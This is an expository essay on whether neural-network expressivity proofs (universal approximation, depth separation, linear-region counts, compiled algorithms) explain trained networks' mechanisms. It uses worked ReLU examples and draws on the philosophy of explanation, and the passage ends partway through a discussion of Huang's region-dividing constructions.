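# Do Expressivity Proofs Explain the Black Box of Deep Learning?

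## The black-box problem and the claim an expressivity proof makes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's general form, or architecture, and a computer then trains the network by adjusting the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses networks with several successive stages of calculation, called layers. These networks classify images, play Go and write text. Researchers commonly call them black boxes because even the people who trained a network can rarely explain how it arrives at its outputs.

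An expressivity proof establishes that, for a given kind of architecture, there are weights with which the network computes or approximates a given function. Some authors have offered such proofs as answers to the black-box complaint, especially proofs that construct a network by dividing its input space into regions and giving each region the right output. Whether such a proof can answer the complaint depends on what the complaint is about and on what the proof establishes about the weights a particular network has after training.

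Trained networks are called black boxes even though anyone who has a network's file can print every weight, run the network on any input and record every intermediate number. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add that the training process isn't hidden either, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a reversal of the usual order of science: physicists look for the equations behind what they observe, while people who study networks start with the equations and must experiment to find out what they mean.

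*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point by distinguishing completeness from interpretability. A list of all the operations and parameters in a network is a complete explanation of it, but is useless to a human reader. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about fifty million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture.

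### A network small enough to compute by hand

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that fits on three lines. Its building block is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Here the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. All the biases in the example are zero. The first layer has three units:

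$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, y), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -y).$$

The second layer takes those three numbers as its inputs, and the output combines the results:

$$k_1 = \max(0, -h_1 + h_2 - h_3), \quad k_2 = \max(0, h_2), \quad k_3 = \max(0, h_3),$$

$$N(x, y) = k_1 - k_2 + k_3.$$

For the input (1, 3), the first layer gives 1, 3, 0, the second gives 2, 3, 0, and the output is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. For the input (3, 2), the first layer gives 3, 2, 0. The sum entering $k_1$ is −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero, and the output is −2.

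On the input (1, 3), the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, giving the activation pattern 110 110. For a fixed pattern, each unit that is on passes its sum forward unchanged and each unit that is off outputs zero, so the network's output is an affine function of its input, that is, a linear function to which biases can add a constant. The pattern 110 110 occurs exactly when $x > 0$ and $y > x$, and throughout this wedge of the plane the network computes $(-x + y) - y = -x$. The wedge is a region, meaning a set of inputs that share one activation pattern.

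Six units allow 64 combinations of on and off, but only seven occur in this network. Two of those occur only on the line $y = 0$, so only five regions have any area. These five regions share three formulas, with 0 in the upper left quarter, $-x$ in the wedge, and $-y$ everywhere else. The literature has not always distinguished between counting regions by activation pattern and counting them by formula. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a region with a single activation pattern is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The larger pieces on which one formula holds need not be convex, and the $-y$ piece in this example is not.

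For a network this small, we can do more than list regions. The units $h_2$ and $h_3$ together carry $y$ through the first layer, since $\max(0, y) - \max(0, -y) = y$. The sum entering $k_1$ is therefore $y - \max(0, x)$, and the last step subtracts $y$. So the network computes $\max(0,\, y - \max(0, x)) - y$, which simplifies to $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. This kind of account gives the network's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how its weights combine them to produce the output.

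People chose this network's weights by hand for a purpose, rather than training it. In practice, a computer starts from random weights and repeats a small correction many times. Let $\theta$ be the full list of weights and biases, and let $L(\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of the error on the training examples. The basic correction replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the weights it settles on are the learned weights. The rule includes nothing about regions, pairs of units that carry a value between them, or any other plan a person might have had.

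### Four questions under one name

Authors who write about opening the black box want quite different things. *Opening the black box of deep learning*, a 2018 paper of that title, takes the problem to be why people use such deep models and why deep learning succeeds. *Deep Neural Networks as the Semi-classical Limit of Topological Quantum Neural Networks* (2022) puts two complaints under the one name: there is no principled account of how networks generalise, that is, perform well on data outside their training set, and people cannot easily read their internal operation. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) attaches the phrase to activation patterns and the regions that go with them. At least four questions are in play:

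- Representation: which functions can this architecture compute, for some choice of weights?
- Training: why does gradient descent, given limited data, find weights that work well on new inputs?
- Mechanism: what do these learned weights compute, and by way of which intermediate quantities?
- Decision: why did this input get this output, in terms that the person who wants to know can use?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Hanin and Rolnick illustrate the gap between representation and training with two nested sets. The outer set contains every function that an architecture can express. The smaller, inner set contains the functions that the network has a non-negligible chance of learning by gradient descent. A proof that the outer set is larger does not imply that the inner set is larger too.

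An explanation of why training succeeds may also leave the trained network's mechanism unexplained. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) attributes successful generalisation to statistical features of the data, but concedes that these features may be too complex for people to grasp, in which case the explanation might do little for interpretability. Simon and colleagues expect a division of labour between a theory of training, which they compare to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a trained network's mechanism from its weights and activations.

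Explaining a decision from a network's mechanism requires something that the weights do not contain. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with what a field already knows. They argue that any explainability requires some interpretability first. In one sense, it is easy to say why the hand-sized network gives its output for (3, 2): $x$ exceeds $y$, so $k_1$ is off and the output is $-y$. But if the inputs were two measurements on a patient, a doctor would learn very little from that answer.

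### Senses of opacity

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make the complaint precise by defining what makes a system transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks.

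Stargalla and colleagues' network is simulatable, but ResNet is not, because it needs ten billion operations per picture. By the same criterion, Lipton observes, a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a model is not transparent just because its type is usually considered transparent.

The meaning of the terms has also changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton's framework but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Every network with published weights meets a literal reading of that standard, but meeting it doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand.

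In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) examines systems that are opaque even to their skilled makers, leaving aside those that a company keeps secret. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that each can occur without the others. Someone might understand every line of a program that scores the risk of reoffending and still miss that the arrest records it uses are racially biased.

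Neural networks show the difference between predicting an output and explaining it. Given the weights and an image, one can in principle trace the response of every unit and predict the classification, at least in a smaller network. One may still have no idea why the network classifies the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that results from it. Engineers know the first because they wrote it, but they lack functional transparency about the second, which an answer to the mechanism question would provide.

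Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that opacity is always relative to a person. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik calls a system opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the things the person could cite in explaining what the system does. For most people, these elements are not the weights. In Zednik's example of a bank's risk-scoring system, a rejected applicant wants to know which facts about income or address counted against the application, and the answer lies in regularities in the world outside the program. An engineer who has to change the system's behaviour needs to know the internal variables that stand between input and output. A theorem about regions, offered as a way into the black box, could most plausibly help the engineer, or a researcher with the same interest in how the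 system works.

### Two claims and their quantifiers

Write $N_\theta$ for the function that an architecture computes when its weights are $\theta$. A typical expressivity proof establishes a statement of this form:

$$\forall f \in \mathcal{F} \;\; \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists\, \theta : \quad |N_\theta(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } x \in K.$$

The claim is that for every target function $f$ in some class and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist weights $\theta$ that keep the network's output within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on every input in the domain $K$. The number of units usually depends on $f$ and $\varepsilon$. The universal approximation theorem has this form, with continuous functions as the targets. Other versions require the network to match the target exactly. Stargalla and colleagues cite one such result, by Arora and colleagues, that every continuous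 function made of finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network. Some proofs show only that suitable weights exist, while others give a construction that turns $f$ and $\varepsilon$ into specific weights.

An interpretability claim starts from weights that are already there. Call them $\theta^*$, and let $h_i(x; \theta^*)$ be the numbers that layer $i$ produces on input $x$. Someone proposes an algorithm with intermediate results $s_1, s_2$ and so on, and claims:

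$$\text{for the given } \theta^*: \quad h_i(x; \theta^*) \approx s_i(x) \;\text{ at each layer } i, \text{ for inputs } x \text{ from a distribution } D.$$

This is a short version of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. They contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation's outputs match the network's. *Mechanistic?* (2024) similarly describes mechanistic interpretability, in its narrow technical sense, as the discovery of causal mechanisms at the level of intermediate representations.

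An expressivity proof shows that some weights compute a given function $f$. We can't infer from this what computation a network's learned weights perform, which is the question in interpretability. The learned weights may compute a different function, or they may compute exactly $f$ in a different way.

The hand-sized network shows how little it takes. Keep the architecture and the first layer, and change the rest to

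$$k_1 = \max(0, h_1 - h_2 + h_3), \quad k_2 = \max(0, h_1), \quad N(x, y) = k_1 - k_2,$$

with $k_3$ unused. The outputs agree with those of the original on every input. On (1, 3), however, the original has $k_1 = 2$ and the altered network has $k_1 = 0$, because one computes how far $y$ exceeds $\max(0, x)$ and the other how far it falls short. Either set of weights proves that the architecture can represent the function. A correct description of one mechanism is a false description of the other.

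Theorems about architectures can still apply to learned weights in two ways. First, some theorems, such as Hanin and Rolnick's convexity result, hold for every $\theta$, including $\theta^*$. But they also hold for the random weights at the start of training, so they cannot by themselves identify what training added. Second, impossibility results apply to learned weights too. If no weights of a given architecture compute $f$, researchers can rule out the hypothesis that the trained network computes it.

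### How it could work and how it does work

Philosophers of science have discussed the same gap in other fields since the 1950s, when William Dray introduced the idea of explaining how something could possibly happen. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) applies this idea to models of mechanisms. A model can reproduce a system's inputs and outputs without explaining them. Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

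Craver calls a model how-possibly if it describes parts and activities that would produce the behaviour, but there is only loose evidence that the system contains them. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that in fact produce the behaviour, and how-plausibly models fall in between. More sophisticated mathematics does not make a model any closer to how-actually. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse drew on established laws of physics and chemistry and predicted a great deal, yet the pair insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Researchers worked out the details of the mechanism later.

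A construction in an expressivity proof is a perfectly rigorous how-possibly model of a trained network. A bare existence proof gives less. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, and only a proof that exhibits the weights does the latter. Both kinds of proof still have some explanatory value. Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, argues that some how-possibly explanations in science spell out a possible process, while others place the thing under study within a space of constrained possibilities. Constructions do the first, and theorems about what an architecture can and cannot represent do the second. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also credits approximation theorems with partial explanatory value, because they shed light on how networks can learn very complex tasks at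 all. They deserve that credit on the question of what networks can represent. Nguyen is more guarded about mechanism, and warns that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, many of them proposed after the fact.

Craver wants more than a fit to behaviour because someone who knows the actual mechanism can predict what will happen when a part of it changes. This gives a test for any account of a trained network, whether it comes from a theorem, a map of regions or an experiment. The network must contain the intermediate quantities in the account, and interfering with them must change the output as the account predicts. The two small networks give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart. But if $k_1$ is held at zero while each processes (1, 3), the first network's output drops from −1 to −3 and the second's stays at −1.

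## Existence and depth theorems

The best-known expressivity proof is the universal approximation theorem. In its original form it covers networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. With $m$ units, such a network computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of unit $j$, $a_j$ is the weight on that unit's output, and $\sigma$ is the fixed activation function inside each unit. According to the theorem, for every continuous function $f$ on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some number of units $m$ and some choice of weights and biases give $|F(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ at every point of the cube.

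George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for continuous sigmoidal activation functions, which tend to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with colleagues, published closely related theorems the same year. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) remark in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* on how different the three techniques are. The ReLU is not sigmoidal, since it grows without limit. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous activation function makes one-hidden-layer networks universal if and only if it is not a polynomial, a condition the ReLU meets. The earlier theorems gave only sufficient conditions, as Berzal (2026) points out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*.

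Polynomial activations fail in shallow networks because adding units doesn't raise the degree. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, every unit computes a quadratic function of the input, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, however many units there are. Extra layers remove this obstacle because each one can double the degree. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that once depth is unlimited, a single non-affine activation function is enough for universality, provided that the activation functions are tame (their condition excludes infinitely jagged curves, for example). So almost any network that is not an affine function belongs to a universal family.

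### Proofs with and without weights

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction, so it doesn't construct a network or give any weights to examine. Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020) sketch the steps in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Two standard theorems of analysis then guarantee that positive and negative mass, not zero everywhere, can be spread over the cube so that the output of every possible unit, weighted by this mass, sums to zero. But a sigmoidal unit with very large weights is close to a switch, with the value 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If the weighted sum is zero for every such switch, the mass must be zero everywhere, which is a contradiction.

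Other proofs do write the weights down. Mukherjee and Talukdar start with the easiest one, for a function $f$ of one variable whose steepness never exceeds $C$. The units here are pure switches: $\sigma(z)$ is 1 when $z \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Cut the interval $[0,1]$ into $m = \lceil C/\varepsilon \rceil$ equal cells (the brackets mean rounding up), call their left ends $t_0 = 0, t_1, \dots, t_{m-1}$, and set

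$$F(x) = f(t_0)\,\sigma(x - t_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \big[f(t_j) - f(t_{j-1})\big]\,\sigma(x - t_j).$$

For a given $x$, the units with thresholds at or below $x$ are on. Their output weights sum to $f(t_\ell)$, where $t_\ell$ is the left end of the cell containing $x$. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has steepness at most 2, so 20 units suffice for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $x = 0.33$, the seven units with thresholds from 0 to 0.30 are on, and the network outputs $0.30^2 = 0.09$, compared with the true value of 0.1089.

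ReLU units can do the same job with bumps instead of steps. Now let $\sigma$ be the ReLU. Three units make a bump of height 1 centred on $c$:

$$B_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{\delta}\big[\sigma(x - c + \delta) - 2\sigma(x - c) + \sigma(x - c - \delta)\big].$$

This bump function rises from 0 at $c - \delta$ to 1 at $c$, falls back to 0 at $c + \delta$, and is zero everywhere else. If we space the centres $\delta$ apart and multiply each bump by the value of $f$ at its centre, the sum of the bumps equals $f$ at every centre and is linear between neighbouring centres. For $d$ inputs, Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, places a bump at each of the $(N+1)^d$ points of a grid. These bumps overlap and add up to 1 everywhere, and a polynomial fitted to $f$ near each grid point replaces the single value of $f$.

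In all these constructions the network works like a lookup table. It finds the cell and returns the value that the proof has stored there. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) build such a table explicitly, with a spike at every input that a computer can represent at a given precision. The layers that make the spikes are the same for every target function. Only the output weights change, and they are the target's values at those inputs. With seven binary digits and a sign, a single input can take 255 values, so there are $255^{784}$ possible images of 784 pixels, a number with 1,887 digits. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart call the size of such networks "wildly infeasible".

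### Why a table cannot explain generalisation

Filling in the table requires knowing $f$ in every cell, but training supplies values in very few of them. Mukherjee and Talukdar estimate that the $d$-dimensional version uses around $(1/\delta)^d$ units for cells of side $\delta$. With twenty inputs and cells a tenth of a unit wide, there are $10^{20}$ cells, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. People who ask why a trained network generalises want to know what it does in the rest.

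The theorem doesn't help here because it applies equally to any continuous target. Suppose that $f$ gives the right answer everywhere, while another continuous function $g$ agrees with $f$ on every training example but is badly wrong elsewhere. Some weights bring a network close to $f$, and others bring it close to $g$. Both networks fit the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

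Theorists keep these matters apart in their accounting. Let $E(w)$ be the average error of weights $w$ over all the inputs a network might meet, and $E_n(w)$ the average over its $n$ training examples. Let $w^*$ be the best weights for the first measure and $\hat{w}$ the best for the second. Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, derive

$$E(w) \;\le\; E(w^*) \;+\; 2\sup_{v}\,|E(v) - E_n(v)| \;+\; \big[E_n(w) - E_n(\hat{w})\big].$$

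The leading term is the approximation error, which is the error that would remain even with ideal weights for the architecture. The middle term depends on how unrepresentative a finite sample can be, and the bracketed term depends on how far training falls short of the best fit. Universal approximation theorems bound only the leading term. Gühring and colleagues add that practically all approximation results ignore how the data are distributed, since they measure error over the whole domain.

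Sharper theorems restrict the target functions and bound the number of units needed. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that a one-hidden-layer network with $m$ units can approximate functions with a certain bound on their high frequencies with error at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{m}$. This helps limit the number of units needed in high dimensions, but it too bounds only the leading term. Berzal concludes that approximation theorems give no guarantees about efficiency, training or generalisation, with Barron's rates as a partial exception on efficiency.

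### The tent map

If one hidden layer is already enough, it is not obvious why anyone should want more. The standard answer uses a function small enough to work out by hand. With $\sigma$ the ReLU, define on $[0,1]$

$$T(x) = 2\sigma(x) - 4\sigma\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When $x$ is below one half, the unit with weight $-4$ is off and $T(x) = 2x$. Above one half, both units are on and $T(x) = 2x - 4x + 2 = 2 - 2x$. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent.

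Applying $T$ repeatedly, $k$ times in total, gives a function written $T^k$. As $x$ moves from 0 to 1, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 over the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the right half. Since $T^{k+1}(x) = T^k(T(x))$, the graph of $T^{k+1}$ is a half-width copy of the graph of $T^k$ followed by its mirror image. The number of linear pieces therefore doubles at every step: $T$ has 2 pieces, $T^2$ has 4, with breaks at ¼, ½ and ¾, and $T^k$ has $2^k$. Each application of $T$ adds one more layer of two units, so the sawtooth $T^k$ uses $2k$ units.

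In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends the graph in at most one place, where its sum changes sign. With $m$ units, the graph has at most $m$ bends and therefore at most $m + 1$ pieces. For $k = 10$, the sawtooth has 1,024 pieces, so a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce it exactly. Ten layers of two units each do so with 20.

The same tent is useful for smoother functions. Dmitry Yarotsky's proof about approximating smooth functions, which Ye follows, starts from the identity

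$$x^2 = x - \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \frac{T^s(x)}{4^s} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1.$$

If the sum stops after ten terms, the error is at most $1/2^{22}$, less than one part in four million. Ye's network for this has 31 units, including the output, and allows connections that skip layers. A network that can square can also multiply, because $xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big)$, and it can build any polynomial from products. The proof gives no evidence that a trained network multiplies by adding up sawtooth waves.

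### Depth separation

The tent map alone does not rule out that a shallower network could come close to the sawtooth, or that networks of intermediate depth could do nearly as well as deep ones. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) rules out both by counting pieces. Adding a function with $p$ pieces to one with $q$ pieces gives at most $p + q$ pieces, but feeding one into the other can give $pq$. A ReLU network with one input and $l$ layers of $m$ units therefore has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer.

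Telgarsky's test is to classify $2^k$ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A function with $t$ pieces can cross the level ½ at most $2t - 1$ times, so it divides the points into at most $2t$ runs, each with a single predicted label. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of the predictions are wrong because the true labels alternate. With $k = 23$ there are 8,388,608 points, and a network with two units in each of 46 layers classifies all of them correctly. It has 46 layers rather than 23 because Telgarsky passes each tent through an extra ReLU. Every network with two layers of at most 512 units each misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

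Telgarsky (2016) later proved a stronger version in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number $k$ and any number of inputs, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units whose average gap from any ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units is at least 1/64. For $k = 20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of twenty layers would need more than a million to get closer than that. The theorem also applies to weighted sums of decision trees, for which the lower bound is higher, at about $2^{k^3}$ tree nodes.

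The relevance of this result to ordinary tasks depends on how typical the hard functions are, and sawtooths are fairly unusual. The slopes of $T^{10}$ are $\pm 1{,}024$, so changing the input by a thousandth can move the output from one extreme to the other. Eldan and Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), found an exponential gap between networks with two and three layers for functions whose steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. That is much milder, but *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem whether there is a separation for functions whose steepness stays bounded as the number of inputs grows.

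*Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (2020) criticises separation results for showing that some function needs depth without characterising the class of functions that do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, of its own version of Telgarsky's theorem, that practical tasks need not have this structure and that training need not discover the compact deep network. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent finds sawtooth functions.

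### Counting the most regions possible

The tent map folds the interval at its midpoint, so two different inputs reach the next layer as the same number, and whatever that layer does to the number applies to both inputs. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio worked out the corresponding geometry for several input variables in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013). In a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and counting regions is the old problem of how many parts $n$ such boundaries can cut space into. In a deep network, a layer can map several regions onto the same set of activations, so later boundaries cut all of those regions at once.

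Montúfar and colleagues improved the resulting bound in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). With $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n \ge d$ units each, some choice of weights gives at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{d} \right\rfloor^{d(L-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

linear regions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The sum on the right is the most that one layer of $n$ units can produce, and the factor in front comes from the folding. Take two inputs and three hidden layers of eight units. The factor is $4^4 = 256$, the sum is $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$, and their product is 9,472. This network has 177 weights and biases. A one-hidden-layer network with the same 177 has 44 units and can reach at most $1 + 44 + 946 = 991$ regions.

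Berzal overstates results of this kind in calling them "a rigorous mathematical explanation for the use of deep learning models". The bound explains why a deep network could have a great many regions if someone chose its weights for that purpose. It would explain why people use deep networks only if useful functions needed that many regions and training produced them. Trained networks may have far fewer regions than the maximum, and a function with many regions can still be wrong.

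Upper bounds on the number of linear regions apply to networks with learned weights, and *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra et al., 2017) tightened them. But the bounds don't determine where the regions lie or what the network computes on each one.

### Compiling algorithms into networks

The theorems so far treat the target as a curve or surface to match, and measure its difficulty by how smooth it is. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues object that smoothness is a poor measure. By the usual standard, the square-root function is as rough as a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid. Classical theory therefore predicts that both need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ units, even though only the square root has a short description.

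They propose to measure difficulty by the cost of computing the function. Their starting point is a circuit, a diagram of elementary operations (gates) such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum, with wires that carry each result to the next gate. The proof replaces every gate by a small network that imitates it and leaves the wiring as it was. Suppose that a circuit of additions and multiplications computes a single number to within $\varepsilon$, and that it has depth $\Delta$, width $\Upsilon$, $|E|$ wires and at most $r$ inputs to a gate. The resulting network stays within $2\varepsilon$ of the target and has

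$$\text{depth } O(\Delta \log r), \qquad \text{width } O(d + \Upsilon + |E|),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". For the square root, their theory predicts about $1/\varepsilon$ units instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The bounds are looser for circuits that also take maxima, and include a factor that grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $k$ places shows how the replacement works. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm keeps a table of the shortest distance $d_{ij}$ found so far between places $i$ and $j$. It takes each place $v$ in turn and checks whether a detour through $v$ is shorter:

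$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min(d_{ij},\; d_{iv} + d_{vj}) = d_{ij} - \max(0,\; d_{ij} - d_{iv} - d_{vj}).$$

The right-hand side contains exactly one ReLU. About $k^3$ of these updates, connected in the right order, give a ReLU network that solves the problem, and anyone who knows the algorithm can tell what each unit does. If we knew only that shortest distances change gradually with the road lengths, the classical bound on the number of weights would be of order $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$ for some constant $c$. For a fixed $k$, the number of weights in the compiled network grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

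A compiled network improves on the lookup table because its intermediate quantities have meaning and its size reflects the structure of the problem. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) prove an exact version for ReLU networks on digital computers. They say their theorem provides a basic form of interpretability, because the constructed network carries out a traceable sequence of operations. It does, but the sequence is traceable because they designed the network to follow it. The 2026 paper also uses the terms "black-box" and "white-box", but to describe how much one knows about the *target function* before building the network. In the white-box setting the algorithm is known in advance, whereas people studying a trained network are trying to find it.

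One also cannot infer the algorithm from the function, as the two hand-sized networks illustrated. Bellman–Ford, another method for finding shortest routes, compiles into a different network that gives the same answers. The bounds also do not cover training time or the numerical precision of the weights, as stated in the 2026 paper.

### What universality leaves undecided

These theorems explain why a big enough network of almost any design is not prevented by its form from doing a task. This was a real concern when the only networks had no hidden layers and could not compute "one or the other but not both". The theorems also explain how depth can reduce the number of units needed, by letting a network reuse earlier results. They establish limits too. A network with one input and one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units cannot compute $T^{10}$, however it is trained. Telgarsky's 2016 paper proves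 a broader limit. If there are enough randomly labeled points relative to a network's layers and parameters, it is very likely that every setting of the weights gets at least a quarter of them wrong.

However, universality is common. Karl Weierstrass proved that some polynomial comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of any continuous function on a closed interval. The proof of the non-polynomial condition that Gühring and colleagues sketch even relies on this theorem, which it applies after showing that networks can approximate every power of $x$. A decision tree can reproduce the staircase above by testing whether $x$ is at least 0.5, then whether it is at least 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, and a printed table of values can reproduce it too.

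A network with a fixed number of units can even be universal. Gühring and colleagues report a proof that there is an activation function, useless in practice, with which two hidden layers of $2d + 1$ and $4d + 3$ units can approximate every continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy. For two inputs, that is sixteen units in total, with all the complexity in the activation function and the weights.

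Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues call approximation power "a baseline rather than a differentiator" and advise people to choose architectures on other grounds, such as how well they train. The point applies even more strongly to two networks with the same architecture. An image classifier trained on correct labels will learn very different things from a copy trained on randomly shuffled labels, but the same universality theorems apply to both.

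## Region-dividing constructions offered as an explanation

Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* that universality cannot account for the success of deep networks in particular. An explanation therefore has to cover what the extra layers do. One answer is that each layer divides the part of the input space that earlier layers have left unfinished. Changcun Huang, of the Shuitu Institute of Applied Mathematics in Chongqing, has developed this answer in a series of papers and presents it as a way to understand the black box. Huang starts with hand-designed networks in *Interpretations of Deep Learning by Forests and Haar Wavelets* (2019) and tries to explain trained networks in the later papers.

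### Cutting one region without disturbing the others

A ReLU unit is positive on one side of a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. In a network with one hidden layer, adding a unit changes the output everywhere on that side. In Huang's example, one line separates a group of correctly classified points below it from a mixed group above. A second line can split the mixed group, but some of the points below the first line also lie on the second line's positive side and may now be misclassified. Another line can correct those errors but may introduce others.

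A second layer avoids the problem. Take the points (1, 2), (−3, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose that the points above the line $y = 0$ need further dividing while those below do not. Give the first layer two units whose boundaries almost coincide:

$$h_1 = \max(0, y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, y + 0.1x).$$

The point (1, 2) becomes (2, 2.1), and (−3, 1) becomes (1, 0.7). The point (2, −1) becomes (0, 0), as does every other point below both lines. Nothing is lost for the two upper points, since $y = h_1$ and $x = 10(h_2 - h_1)$. A unit in the second layer can now cut the upper points along the vertical line $x = 0$:

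$$k = \max(0,\; 10h_2 - 10h_1).$$

This gives 1 for (1, 2) and 0 for (−3, 1). It also gives 0 for (2, −1), even though $x$ is positive there. In a single hidden layer, the unit $\max(0, x)$ would have output 2 at that point and changed the result.

With $n$ inputs, the layer needs $n$ units whose hyperplanes nearly coincide. Points on the positive side of every hyperplane reach the next layer through an invertible affine map, so straight cuts in that layer correspond to straight cuts in the input space. Points on the zero side of every hyperplane are all mapped to the origin. The hyperplanes must lie close enough together that no data point falls in the wedges between them. This is always possible for a finite set of points, but it requires larger weights in the next layer.

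Two details of the 2019 proof need repair. First, Huang treats it as enough that no two hyperplanes are parallel, but this fails with three or more inputs. No two of the planes $x = 0$, $y = 0$ and $x + y = 0$ are parallel, yet units with these boundaries output $x$, $y$ and $x + y$, which do not determine $z$. It is enough for the $n \times n$ weight matrix to be invertible, a condition the theorems also state. Tilting each hyperplane in a different direction achieves this. The later papers cite Huang (2020), *ReLU Networks Are Universal Approximators via Piecewise Linear or Constant Functions* (*Neural Computation*), for their recipe.

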